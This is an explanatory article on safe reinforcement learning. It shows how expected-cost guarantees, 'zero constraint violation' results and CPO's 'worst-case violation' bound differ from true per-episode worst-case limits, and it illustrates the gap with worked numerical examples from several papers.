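# Misreading expected-cost safety guarantees in reinforcement learning as worst-case guarantees

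## What does a safety guarantee in reinforcement learning consist of?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that its designers chose to reflect how well the task is going. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. For example, a robot should cross a room without running into anyone, and a controller should keep a power grid within its voltage limits.

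Safety guarantees in reinforcement learning are theorems that limit harm, and many of them concern averages. An expected-cost guarantee limits the average harm over many runs of the agent, while a worst-case guarantee limits the harm in every run. Readers can easily mistake the first for the second because papers use the same words ("safe", "satisfies the constraint") for both. The mistake matters most when even one bad run is unacceptable.

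### Policies, costs and budgets

The agent follows a policy: the rule, often random, by which it chooses an action in each state. One run from a starting state to the end is an episode, or trajectory. At each step t the agent pays a cost c_t for unsafe behaviour, zero if nothing bad happens, and over an episode of T steps these costs add up to a total:

C = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T

The budget d is the limit the designer sets on this total. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested agents on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks. In some of them, a robot steers between hazards. In others, it runs and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. The budget is 25 for a whole episode, which lasts at most 1,000 steps.

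The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It specifies the possible states and actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, the distribution of starting states, the reward, the cost and the budget. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came before. If R is the total reward of an episode and E stands for the expectation, the average over all possible episodes weighted by their probabilities, then the agent's problem is

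maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Many papers write J_C for E[C].

Safety guarantees limit the average cost largely because the average is convenient to work with. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) notes that expected cost is linear in how often a policy visits each state and action, so with known transition probabilities the problem becomes a linear programme, which computers solve routinely. A limit on the probability of a high-cost episode lacks this linear structure. Expected cost also has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so an algorithm built to maximise reward can handle both by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward, as *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) explains. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) classes the expected-cost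 approach as relaxed safety, because it gives up the strict requirement that the system never leave a safe set in exchange for average or probabilistic performance.

### What a limit on the average allows

Tetteh and Fleming give an example that shows the size of the gap between an expected-cost guarantee and a worst-case one. With a budget of 25, a policy costs 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. The theory is correct, because the constraint limits only the mean. An algorithm that uses only the mean treats this policy the same as one that costs exactly 10 in every episode.

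Still, the average does buy something. If costs are never negative, it limits how often very expensive episodes can occur, by a result known as Markov's inequality. The derivation is short. Pick a multiple k of the budget. Episodes that cost at least kd contribute at least kd × P(C ≥ kd) to the average, where P stands for probability. All other episodes cost zero or more, so they cannot pull the average back down. Hence kd × P(C ≥ kd) ≤ E[C] ≤ d, and division by kd gives

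P(C ≥ kd) ≤ 1/k

With a budget of 25, at most half of all episodes can cost 50 or more, at most a quarter can cost 100 or more, and at most a tenth can cost 250 or more. These limits are weak, and a policy can reach them. For example, a policy that costs 100 in a quarter of its episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean cost of 25, so it meets the budget. In the running tasks, where no episode can cost more than 1,000, the budget allows the robot to break the speed limit at every step in one episode out of 40.

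At k = 1 the inequality places no limit on how often an episode goes over budget, which is usually what readers care about. A policy can meet an expected-cost budget of 25 and still exceed it in nearly every episode. For example, if its cost is 26 in 96 of 100 episodes and 0 in the other four, its mean cost is 24.96.

Markov's bound requires that costs are never negative. Otherwise, a policy could have a total cost of −1,000 in half its episodes and +1,000 in the other half, for a mean of zero. Some designs use negative costs to reward the agent for safe steps. For example, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost slightly below zero to safe states. Over a whole episode, the total size of these negative costs is at most the permitted failure probability, so they change Markov's bound very little.

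### The five parts

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a common mistake to treat safety as a single concept, because different papers solve different problems. A safety guarantee consists of five choices: the quantity it bounds, the operator it applies to that quantity, the randomness it covers, the time at which it holds, and the assumptions it relies on.

A theorem by Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is a good example because the paper states all five explicitly. Their algorithm learns to control a system whose dynamics it does not know in advance. In one experiment, it drives a remote-controlled race car around a pile of tyres. Someone who read only the introduction, which contains the phrase "maintaining safety at all times", might well conclude that the car never touches the tyres.

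The quantity in the theorem is the total cost of one episode. Other guarantees limit the cost of a single step or a sum over the whole of training, and the definition of that sum determines whether safe periods can offset unsafe ones. A limit on the episode total does not restrict how the harm is distributed within the episode, and unless the budget is zero, it permits some harm in every episode. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) notes that CMDPs in general allow violations in every trajectory as long as their amount stays under the threshold. An agent that takes 20 unsafe steps in each episode complies with a budget of 25, even under a worst-case guarantee.

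The operator turns a random quantity into a claim. It may be an expectation, a probability of at least 1 − δ (where δ is a permitted failure probability), a probability of exactly one, or a statement about every case. Vignola and colleagues place an expectation inside a probability. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the algorithm runs satisfies E[C] ≤ d. If δ is 0.05, there is at least a 90% chance that all the policies keep their average cost within budget, but each of them may still behave like the policy that costs 100 in every tenth episode. In an appendix on the definition of safety, Vignola and colleagues state that the constraint does not guarantee that each realised trajectory costs at most d.

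Every expectation and every probability is taken over particular sources of randomness, which differ between papers. Mestres and colleagues specify theirs as the starting state, the policy's random choices, and the environment's transitions. In the theorem of Vignola and colleagues, the expectation covers the starting state and the noise in the dynamics. The outer probability covers the data that the agent collects while learning and the models that the algorithm samples.

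Lu and Yi's guarantee nests one probability inside another. With probability at least 1 − ζ over the training samples, their algorithm returns a policy whose episodes exceed the budget with probability at most δ. If ζ is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, then in up to one training run in twenty the theorem sets no limit on how often the resulting policy exceeds the budget, and the person who deploys the policy may have no way of knowing whether it came from such a run. A hurried reader could miss this and conclude that the policy is 99% safe.

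Safety guarantees also differ in when they apply. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues mark algorithms with a T if safety holds during training and with a C if it holds after convergence, once learning has settled. A guarantee marked only with a C doesn't cover the agent's behaviour during training. The theorem of Vignola and colleagues covers all training episodes simultaneously, as well as the policy that the algorithm returns at the end.

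The theorem applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. Vignola and colleagues assume that the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and that the true dynamics differ from a prior model by no more than a known amount. They also assume that at least one policy keeps its expected cost below the budget by some margin under all the dynamics this prior knowledge allows. The theorem covers models built from Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives error bars with its predictions, but the race car used an ensemble of neural networks. The car's good behaviour is therefore evidence for the method, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Mestres and colleagues likewise report that the number of trial runs and the step sizes in their robot experiments do not meet the conditions of their proofs.

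Some assumptions change what "safe" means in practice. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the agent has an emergency stop, which resets it to the start whenever it cannot identify a safe action with enough confidence. This assumption is reasonable for a laboratory robot but may not be for a Mars rover, and the paper notes that stops can be too expensive in hazardous places.

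### The main forms as formulas

The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists seven common kinds of constraint. The table below writes them in a single notation, without discounting, and adds the worst-case constraint and the chance constraint on total cost that Lu and Yi study. N is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, and b is a limit on the cost of one step. The last column applies each constraint to the policy that costs 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 10, assuming that each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 25.

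| Form | Formula | Does the 90/10 policy pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ d | Yes, at 10 |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[N] ≤ d | Yes, at 10 |
| Chance constraint on unsafe states | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ | Only if δ is at least 0.1 |
| Expected cost at each step | E[c_t] ≤ b_t for every t | Yes, if b_t is 0.025 and the unsafe steps fall evenly over 1,000 steps |
| Total cost, almost surely | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | No |
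| Cost at each step, almost surely, fixed limit | P(c_t ≤ b) = 1 for every t | No, for any b below 1 |
| Cost at each step, almost surely, changing limit | P(c_t ≤ b_t) = 1 for every t | No, if b_t is the budget still left |
| Chance constraint on total cost | P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ | Only if δ is at least 0.1 |
| Worst case | C ≤ d in every episode that the model allows | No |

The row on expected cost at each step is easy to misread because the formula averages over episodes, even though "at every time step" sounds strict. In the example, the average cost at any given step is only 0.01 because the average includes the 90 clean episodes as well as the 10 bad ones.

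An almost-sure guarantee allows violations in episodes that are possible under the model but have probability zero, such as those in which a continuous noise term takes one exact value. A worst-case guarantee covers these episodes too. The two guarantees are equivalent when the requirement is that an agent never enter an unsafe state and the model has finitely many states and actions. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) explains that this is because any violation occurs after finitely many steps and therefore has positive probability.

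### Which form implies which

A worst-case limit on total cost implies the almost-sure limit with the same budget. The almost-sure limit implies both the expected-cost limit and the chance constraint for any δ. The converses don't hold in general. For example, the 90/10 policy meets the expected-cost limit but violates the almost-sure limit.

Neither the expected-cost limit nor the chance constraint implies the other. The 90/10 policy meets the expected-cost limit but fails a chance constraint at δ = 0.01. A chance constraint limits how often episodes exceed the budget, but not by how much. A policy with a cost of 25 in 99 of 100 episodes and 1,000 in the other therefore meets the same chance constraint, even though its mean cost of 34.75 exceeds the expected-cost limit.

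A designer can turn a limit on expected cost into a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget by tightening it. By Markov's inequality, E[C] ≤ δd is enough for P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ, where d is the budget and δ is the allowed failure rate. For a budget of 25 and a failure rate of 1%, this means lowering the limit on the mean from 25 to 0.25. This is often stricter than necessary, since many policies with a higher mean also keep 99% of their episodes within budget.

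The same method works when the aim is to avoid unsafe states altogether. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so E[N] ≤ δ implies P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ. Chen and colleagues, who build on *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019), express this in terms of the expected fraction of time that the agent spends in safe states: if this is at least 1 − δ/T, the whole trajectory is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. They add that the converse is false. An agent that spends all 1,000 steps in unsafe states in one episode out of 100, and none in the rest, is safe with probability 0.99, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 10, which is a thousand times the 0.01 that the tightened condition allows.

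*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) covers problems in which the agent can incur a cost at most once, because the first accident is final. If that cost is 1, the expected cost equals the probability of an accident, so a limit on the expected cost is already a chance constraint and needs no tightening.

Discounting can undermine this argument by loosening the probability bound. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so later harm counts for less. For an episode of 500 steps and γ = 0.99, a formula from Mestres and colleagues turns an intended failure rate of 1% into a bound of about 30%, which an agent that goes wrong only at the last step can reach. Their remedy is a stricter limit.

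Limits on the cost of each step are related to limits on the total cost through the remaining budget, which is d minus the costs so far. If costs are never negative, the total stays within d exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues' survey uses this to show that the almost-sure limit on the total is a special case of the almost-sure limit at each step, if the per-step limit may change over time.

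Their survey makes the parallel claim for expectations, with the average remaining budget as the limit. This version is correct but less useful than it looks, because the average remaining budget depends on the policy, so the designer cannot set it in advance. If the designer instead fixes limits for each step that add up to d, then keeping the expected cost at every step within its limit keeps the expected total within d. The converse fails, because a policy can keep its expected total within d and still exceed the limit at some step.

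A high probability of safety at each step does not imply a high probability of safety over a whole episode. If each of 1,000 steps is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, only about 37% of episodes contain no unsafe step. "Safe with probability 99.9%" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it refers to a step or an episode.

There is one point at which the average and the almost-sure forms do meet. If costs are never negative and the budget is zero, E[C] ≤ 0 forces C to be zero with probability one, for there is nothing to balance a positive cost against. Chen and colleagues likewise observe that their tightened constraint and the chance constraint become equivalent at δ = 0. (The phrase "zero violation" usually refers to something else, zero excess over a budget that is itself positive.)

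### A constraint is not yet a guarantee

All of these formulas specify what a designer wants, but an algorithm may not achieve it. Many algorithms for CMDPs penalize cost and increase the penalty while the measured average cost is above the budget. Tetteh and Fleming point out that when the algorithm uses neural networks, this procedure does not guarantee that even the mean cost ends up within the budget. On the navigation task *PointGoal1*, where the budget was 25, they measured mean costs of 47 to 55 for four of five standard algorithms.

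Wachi and colleagues' survey lists 18 algorithms that learn by interacting with their environment and aim to satisfy the expected-cost constraint. According to its table, twelve of them, including several of the best known, have no theoretical safety guarantee, and five have one that holds after convergence. Only DOPE also has a guarantee during training, and that guarantee still covers an expected cost.

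## What does "zero constraint violation" mean?

In optimisation, the violation of a constraint is the amount by which a solution exceeds the limit. A CMDP limits expected cost, so the violation of a policy is

(J_C − d)₊

where (x)₊ stands for x if x is positive and for zero otherwise. A policy with zero violation therefore has an average cost within the budget. Its individual episodes may cost more, and the definition does not count them as violations.

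*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example. At each step the agent either goes left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or goes right, after which nothing more happens. With a limit of 5 on expected damage, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its expected damage is exactly 5, so its constraint violation is zero. But about a third of its episodes do more than 5 units of damage, and about one in 38 does 20 or more. If the limit of 5 applies to every episode instead, the optimal policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Both policies earn the same average reward of 5.

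### Zero violation throughout training

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use the phrase for a strong result about training. Their agent learns over K episodes of T steps each, in a system with finitely many states and actions. At the start it knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards and costs. Before episode k, the algorithm chooses a policy π_k using the data from earlier episodes. Zero violation then means

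P( J_C(π_k) ≤ d for every k from 1 to K ) ≥ 1 − δ

Like the theorem of Vignola and colleagues, this guarantee is a probability statement about expected cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent uses during training has an expected cost within the budget. The agent experiences only one of the episodes that each policy might produce, and the cost of that episode may exceed the budget.

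The algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs a strictly safe policy to begin with, meaning one whose expected cost c₀ is below d, because the agent has no data in the first episode with which to find one. The main theorem also assumes that the agent knows c₀, though Liu and colleagues relax this in an appendix.

After each episode, the algorithm updates its estimates of the costs and transition probabilities. It then deliberately overestimates the cost of each action in each state:

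inflated cost = estimated cost + (1 + T·S) × √(Z/n)

Here S is the number of states, and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that step of the episode. Z is a logarithmic term that grows with the size of the problem, the number of episodes and 1/δ. The square root is a margin of error that shrinks as n grows. The 1 in the brackets covers errors in the estimated cost. The T·S covers errors in the estimated transition probabilities, since any of the S possible next states may be more likely than estimated, and each may lead to up to T in further cost.

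The algorithm uses the inflated costs to compute each policy's average cost and keeps only the policies that stay within d. Liu and colleagues call this a "pessimistically safe" set. The algorithm then picks the policy in this set with the highest estimated reward. It inflates the reward estimates too, which draws the agent towards actions it has rarely tried. Early in training, the inflated costs may be so high that the set is empty, so the algorithm runs the known safe policy until that policy's inflated cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d.

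The proof of safety relies on all the margins of error holding at once, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. When they hold, every policy's inflated expected cost is at least as high as its true expected cost, so a policy that meets the budget with inflated costs also meets it with the true costs.

This caution can be extreme. In a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, 10,000 training episodes and δ = 0.05, the formula inflates the cost of an action by about 4.9 per step, even if the agent has tried that action in all 10,000 episodes. The mean cost of a step is at most 1. The inflated cost of an episode is then at least about 49, while the budget can be at most 10, so the algorithm would run the known safe policy throughout training. It would have zero violation but learn nothing it could use. The theorem's guarantee of good reward applies to much longer training.

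Once the algorithm does move on to other policies, it can cause serious harm and still have zero violation. Liu and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car that must not cross the middle of the road. Suppose each step on the wrong side costs 1 and the budget is 5 per trip. A policy that spends 100 steps on the wrong side in one trip out of 20, and none in the others, has an expected cost of exactly 5. If the car used this policy for 10,000 training trips, about 500 of them would include 100 steps on the wrong side, and the violation would still be zero.

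Liu and colleagues give their definition as a formula before stating the theorem, and their abstract includes the phrase "with arbitrarily high probability". A reader who looks only at the shorter descriptions can easily miss what the guarantee covers. For example, they write that the algorithm maintains "absolute safety with high probability" during exploration, and their results table lists the constraint violation of OptPess-LP as 0.

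More recent work uses the same convention. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends it to problems with too many states to list, and notes that the "episode-wise" constraint applies to policies. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) define a hard constraint as one that the agent satisfies in every episode with high probability, but the constraint again limits the expected cost. Their table also gives a violation of 0 for OptPess-LP, DOPE+ and their own algorithm.

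Zuo and Stradi also analyse an algorithm called S-OPS, which shows how much a "hard" constraint on expected cost can permit. At the start of each episode, S-OPS in effect tosses a weighted coin. Depending on the result, the agent follows either a known safe policy or a new policy for the whole episode. If w is a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's expected cost and w exceeds the budget, then the known policy gets probability

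λ = (w − d) / (w − c₀)

With d = 25, c₀ = 5 and w = 105, λ is 0.8. In one episode out of five, the agent follows a policy whose expected cost may be more than four times the budget. The constraint still holds because the coin toss counts as part of the episode's policy, so the episode's expected cost is at most 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 105 = 25. Zuo and Stradi present this as an advantage, since the agent can gather data on a new policy before determining whether it is feasible.

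### Tightening the budget

Many algorithms for CMDPs come with a theorem that allows some excess over the budget, as long as the excess shrinks with more training. Designers can often reduce it to zero by giving the algorithm a stricter budget than the real one. The method has four steps:

1. Find out how large the excess can be. Suppose a theorem says that, averaged over K rounds of training, the expected cost is at most d + 100/√K. With d = 25 and K = 10,000, the limit is 26, so the excess is at most 1.
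2. Choose a margin at least as large as the excess, here 1, and run the algorithm with a budget of 24.
3. Apply the theorem to the new budget. The average expected cost is now at most 24 + 1 = 25, which is within the real budget.
4. Check that the stricter problem has a solution. There must be a policy whose expected cost is below d by some slack ξ, and the margin must be smaller than ξ. A margin close to ξ can also worsen the theorem's bound, so the two papers discussed next keep it to at most half of ξ.

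The method sacrifices some reward, but only a limited amount. Suppose the optimal policy has an expected cost of 25 and a safer policy has an expected cost of 15. An agent that follows the safer policy in 10% of episodes and the optimal policy in the rest has an expected cost of 24, and it gives up only 10% of the difference in reward between the two policies. The excess shrinks with longer training, so the margin and the lost reward can shrink too.

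A second paper from the same group, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence*, uses this method in an algorithm called PMD-PD-Zero. The algorithm produces a sequence of policies, or iterates, and the margin is a constant divided by their number K. In the notation used here, the theorem says that

( [ (J_C(π_1) − d) + … + (J_C(π_K) − d) ] / K )₊ = 0

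This guarantee is weaker than the one for OptPess-LP because it averages over the iterates before discarding negative values, so iterates under the budget can offset iterates over it. The theorem does not guarantee that any particular iterate, including the last, has an expected cost within the budget.

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm knows ξ and can compute the expected cost of each policy exactly. The paper's table gives the violation as 0, with a footnote that this holds only after some number of iterations. Another version estimates costs from sampled trajectories and does not use tightening. For that version, the paper proves that the averaged violation is at most a chosen accuracy ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

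Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove a similar result. Their constraint sets a minimum for expected utility, a score for desirable behaviour, so they tighten it by raising the minimum. Without tightening, the average shortfall over K iterates is at most

(2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1 − γ)² √K)

where γ is the discount factor. With ξ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 600/√K. Total utility lies between 0 and 10 in that case, and it takes 360,000 iterations to bring the bound down to 1. With a suitable margin and enough iterations, the averaged shortfall is zero. Ding and colleagues also show that some single policy has exactly the average reward and utility of the iterates. A designer who used that policy would meet the constraint on expected utility, even if many of the iterates do not.

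The phrase "zero violation" is loose enough that specialists can overlook differences between its meanings. Ding and colleagues describe the algorithms in both papers by Liu and colleagues as offering zero violation at the end of training, but the theorem for OptPess-LP covers every policy the agent uses during training.

Tightening does not always bring the violation to zero. For cases where no strictly safe policy is available at the start, Liu and colleagues propose another algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, whose margin starts large and shrinks during training. In the first episodes, the margin may exceed the slack, so that no policy can meet the stricter budget. The algorithm violates the constraint early on, but the total excess, after offsetting, stays below a fixed number however long training lasts, so the paper calls the violation "bounded". *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online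 Constrained MDPs* (2026) lowers the limit by a fixed margin when the goal is strict feasibility and raises it by a fixed margin when the goal is relaxed feasibility.

In all these papers, tightening compensates for the algorithm's error but does not reduce the variation in cost between episodes. The 90/10 policy, whose mean cost is 10, would satisfy a budget of either 25 or 24. To limit the probability of a high-cost episode by constraining the mean, a designer needs the much larger budget reduction that Markov's inequality requires.

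### When a zero average does mean zero cost

The exception is a cost that is never negative and has an expectation of exactly zero. Such a cost is zero with probability one. By Markov's inequality, P(C ≥ a) is at most E[C]/a, which is zero for any a above zero. Every positive cost is at least as large as one of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the probability of a positive cost is at most a sum of zeros. The argument also holds with discounting, as long as every step keeps some positive weight.

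The argument fails when the budget is positive. A zero-violation theorem guarantees that the expectation of C − d is at most zero, but C − d is negative whenever an episode costs less than the budget. If the budget is 25, an episode that costs nothing contributes −25, which cancels the +25 from an episode that costs 50.

A designer also cannot set the budget of OptPess-LP to zero. The algorithm requires a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, so if costs are never negative, the budget must be positive. The slack that Ding and colleagues assume similarly rules out a constraint that demands the maximum utility at every step, which is the only constraint that would force perfect behaviour in almost every episode.

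If costs can be negative, any positive budget can be rewritten as a budget of zero. For an episode of 1,000 steps with a budget of 25, subtracting 0.025 from the cost of every step lowers the limit on the expected total to zero. A safe step then costs −0.025 and an unsafe one costs 0.975, but the same policies satisfy the constraint. PMD-PD-Zero has a budget of zero, but it is not the special case because its costs range from −1 to 1.

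Mestres and colleagues use signed costs to obtain a chance constraint. For an episode with T + 1 states, they set the cost of a safe state to −δ/(T + 1) and that of an unsafe state to 1 − δ/(T + 1). The total cost is then N − δ, where N is the number of unsafe states. Requiring the expected total to be at most zero is therefore equivalent to E[N] ≤ δ, and the agent can still fail with probability δ.

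A small expected cost does not imply that every episode has zero cost. An expected cost of 0.01 may come from a cost of 1 in one episode out of 100, or from a cost of 1,000 in one out of 100,000. In the first case, about 10,000 of a million episodes would have a positive cost.

The special case also shows how to define violation so that it covers every episode, by replacing negative values of C − d with zero before taking the average. The result, E[(C − d)₊], is the average excess over the budget. No episode's excess is negative, so if the average is zero, an episode stays within the budget with probability 1. The usual definition, (E[C] − d)₊, takes the average first. For the 90/10 policy with a budget of 25, the usual definition gives zero, while the average excess is 7.5.

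### Violation at each step

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, discard negative values at the level of single steps. They set out three ways to add up violations over K episodes of training:

| Name | Formula |
|---|---|
| Signed violation | Σ_k (J_C(π_k) − d) |
| Strong violation | Σ_k (J_C(π_k) − d)₊ |
| Step-wise violation | Σ_k Σ_t (c(s_{k,t}) − b)₊ |

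In the last row, s_{k,t} is the state the agent visits at step t of episode k, and b is the limit on the cost of a single step. If this step-wise sum is zero, the agent never entered a state with a cost above b. The other two sums depend only on each policy's expected cost, so they stay the same whether the agent happens to have good or bad episodes.

Xiong and colleagues do not promise that this sum will be zero during training. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, starts without any known safe actions and treats states as safe until it has evidence otherwise. It gradually identifies the unsafe states and the states from which every action risks reaching one. The sum grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average violation per step tends to zero. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the bound on the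 sum depends on the number of steps only through logarithmic factors. Xiong and colleagues explain that an agent with no initial knowledge of its surroundings cannot avoid all violations. They also prove that, in some problems, any algorithm that learns to earn near-optimal reward must incur a total violation on the order of the square root of the number of steps.

Xiong and colleagues study a setting in which the agent explores first and learns the reward only later. They call a policy ε-safe if its expected step-wise violation over an episode is at most ε. Because this limits only an expectation, a 0.01-safe policy may still enter an unsafe state in up to 2% of episodes if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least 0.5.

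The choice of definition also affects what an algorithm learns. Xiong and colleagues tested SUCBVI against three CMDP algorithms, including the one by Liu and colleagues. SUCBVI converged to the best reward a policy can get while avoiding unsafe states, whereas the CMDP algorithms converged to the best reward available under a limit on expected cost.

Even a step-wise constraint can apply to an average cost. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which the cost of an action is random, and applies the limit to its mean. With a limit of 0.5, an action that has a cost of 1 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest counts as safe. The paper's algorithm needs no known safe policy, and it also allows violations during exploration.

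Surveys of earlier work can obscure these distinctions. Xiong and colleagues list work by Liu and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Sootla and colleagues as achieving "zero episode-wise violation". But the survey by Wachi and colleagues cites 2022 work by Sootla and colleagues for the almost-sure constraint, which limits the total cost of individual episodes.

### A policy that never enters an unsafe state

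In *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) use "zero constraint violation" in its everyday sense, to mean that the finished policy should never do anything unsafe. They argue that the usual methods cannot learn such a policy because they penalize the agent only after it does something dangerous. Once the agent stops making mistakes, it no longer receives the penalties from which it learns what to avoid.

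Their experiments support this. On four simulated navigation tasks, they trained three standard algorithms with a budget of zero. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so a policy that met this budget exactly would be safe with probability one. But all three algorithms still had a small positive cost at the end of training.

Ma and colleagues replace the penalty with a safety index φ, a number that rises before an accident happens. For collisions, it depends on the distance to an obstacle and on how fast that distance is shrinking. If s is the current state and s′ the next, the policy must satisfy

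φ(s′) ≤ max(φ(s) − η, 0)

where η is a small positive number. When the index is well above zero, it must fall by at least η. When it is at or below zero, it must not rise above zero. A policy that always obeys this rule, and starts in the safe region, never leaves that region. This statement involves no average over episodes.

The result assumes that the environment is deterministic and that every state has some action that satisfies the rule. It also concerns a policy that obeys the rule everywhere, which a real training run may not produce. Ma and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal solution as the number of updates goes to infinity, under further assumptions about the neural networks and learning rates. They acknowledge that violations occur early in training.

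Ma and colleagues' trained policies reached zero violation on the navigation tasks, averaged over five seeds. In a simulated left turn at a road junction, a cost rate of about 0.5% remained. They attribute it to other vehicles, which occasionally hit the car even after it had stopped. A stopped car about to be hit may have no safe action left, so these collisions probably fall outside the theorem's assumptions. The abstract nevertheless reports zero violation in all environments.

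### The meanings side by side

The table lists what each source means by zero violation, together with the special case of zero expected cost.

| Source or case | What is zero | Can a single episode still go over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues | The excess of expected cost over the budget, for every policy used in training, with probability at least 1 − δ | Yes |
| Hard constraints, in the sense of Zuo and Stradi | The same, with any coin toss between policies included in the average | Yes |
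| PMD-PD-Zero, by Liu and colleagues | The excess of expected cost after averaging over all iterates | Yes, and so can the expected cost of an iterate |
| Tightened constraint, by Ding and colleagues | The shortfall in expected utility after averaging over all iterates | Yes, and the expected utility of an iterate can fall short |
| Step-wise violation, by Xiong and colleagues | The sum of all excesses at single steps, as a goal that training approaches | Yes during training; no once the policy avoids all unsafe states |
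| Safety index, by Ma and colleagues | The number of unsafe states that the finished policy enters | No, if the assumptions hold and the policy obeys the rule everywhere |
| Expected cost of exactly zero, with costs that are never negative | The cost of an episode, with probability one | Only in a set of episodes with probability zero |

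## What is bounded when a paper speaks of worst-case violation?

In a theorem that many later papers build on, the "worst case" in "worst-case violation" is the worst policy update, and the theorem bounds the average cost of the policy that results. It does not bound the cost of the most harmful episode, although the phrase sounds as if it does.

The theorem comes from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, CPO for short, trains neural network policies under a limit on expected cost, and it changes the policy in small steps. Proposition 2, whose title contains the words "Worst-Case Constraint Violation", guarantees that after each step

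J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2κ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

- π_k and π_{k+1} are the policies before and after the update.
- J_C is the expected cost, here with discounting, so the cost at step t has weight γ^t.
- d is the budget, and γ is the discount factor.
- κ is the step size, which limits how far the new policy may move from the old one. CPO measures this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and averages it over the states that the old policy visits.
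- ε is the largest effect of a single changed decision. Suppose that in some state the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones. The expected cost then differs from that of the old policy alone, and ε is the largest such difference, up or down, in any state.

The part after d is the slack: the amount by which the expected cost may exceed the budget.

### Where the slack comes from

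CPO has to judge a new policy before running it, using data from the old one. It predicts the new policy's cost as

predicted cost = J_C(π_k) + A / (1 − γ)

Here A is the average extra cost of the new policy's actions, compared with the old policy's, in the states that the old policy visits. The prediction would be exact if A were averaged over the states that the new policy visits. It can be wrong because a robot that starts to cut corners will reach places it rarely visited before.

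Achiam and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the average share of probability that the new policy moves between actions. The limit on the step size keeps this share at or below √(κ/2), which is about 7% when κ is 0.01. The slack is therefore 2γε/(1 − γ)² times √(κ/2). CPO's update allows only policies with a predicted cost of at most d, so the true expected cost is at most d plus the slack. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) derives the bound in the same way.

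"Worst case" therefore refers to the worst policy update. The proposition holds for any new policy that meets the limits on predicted cost and step size, including the one whose cost CPO underestimates most. It does not bound the cost of any single episode, because every cost in the proof is an average over episodes. With a budget of 25, the 90/10 policy would satisfy the bound even if the slack were zero, although it costs 100 in one episode out of ten.

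### How much the bound allows

With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the slack is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, an episode's total discounted cost cannot exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. With a budget of 25, the bound reaches 100 when ε is about 0.054. For any larger ε, the bound is above the maximum possible cost, so it rules nothing out.

An ε of that size is easy to reach. If the new policy is 6 percentage points more likely in one state to take an action that leads to one extra unsafe step, then ε is at least 0.06. This can happen even in a state the agent rarely visits, because ε is a maximum over all states and κ limits only the average change in the policy.

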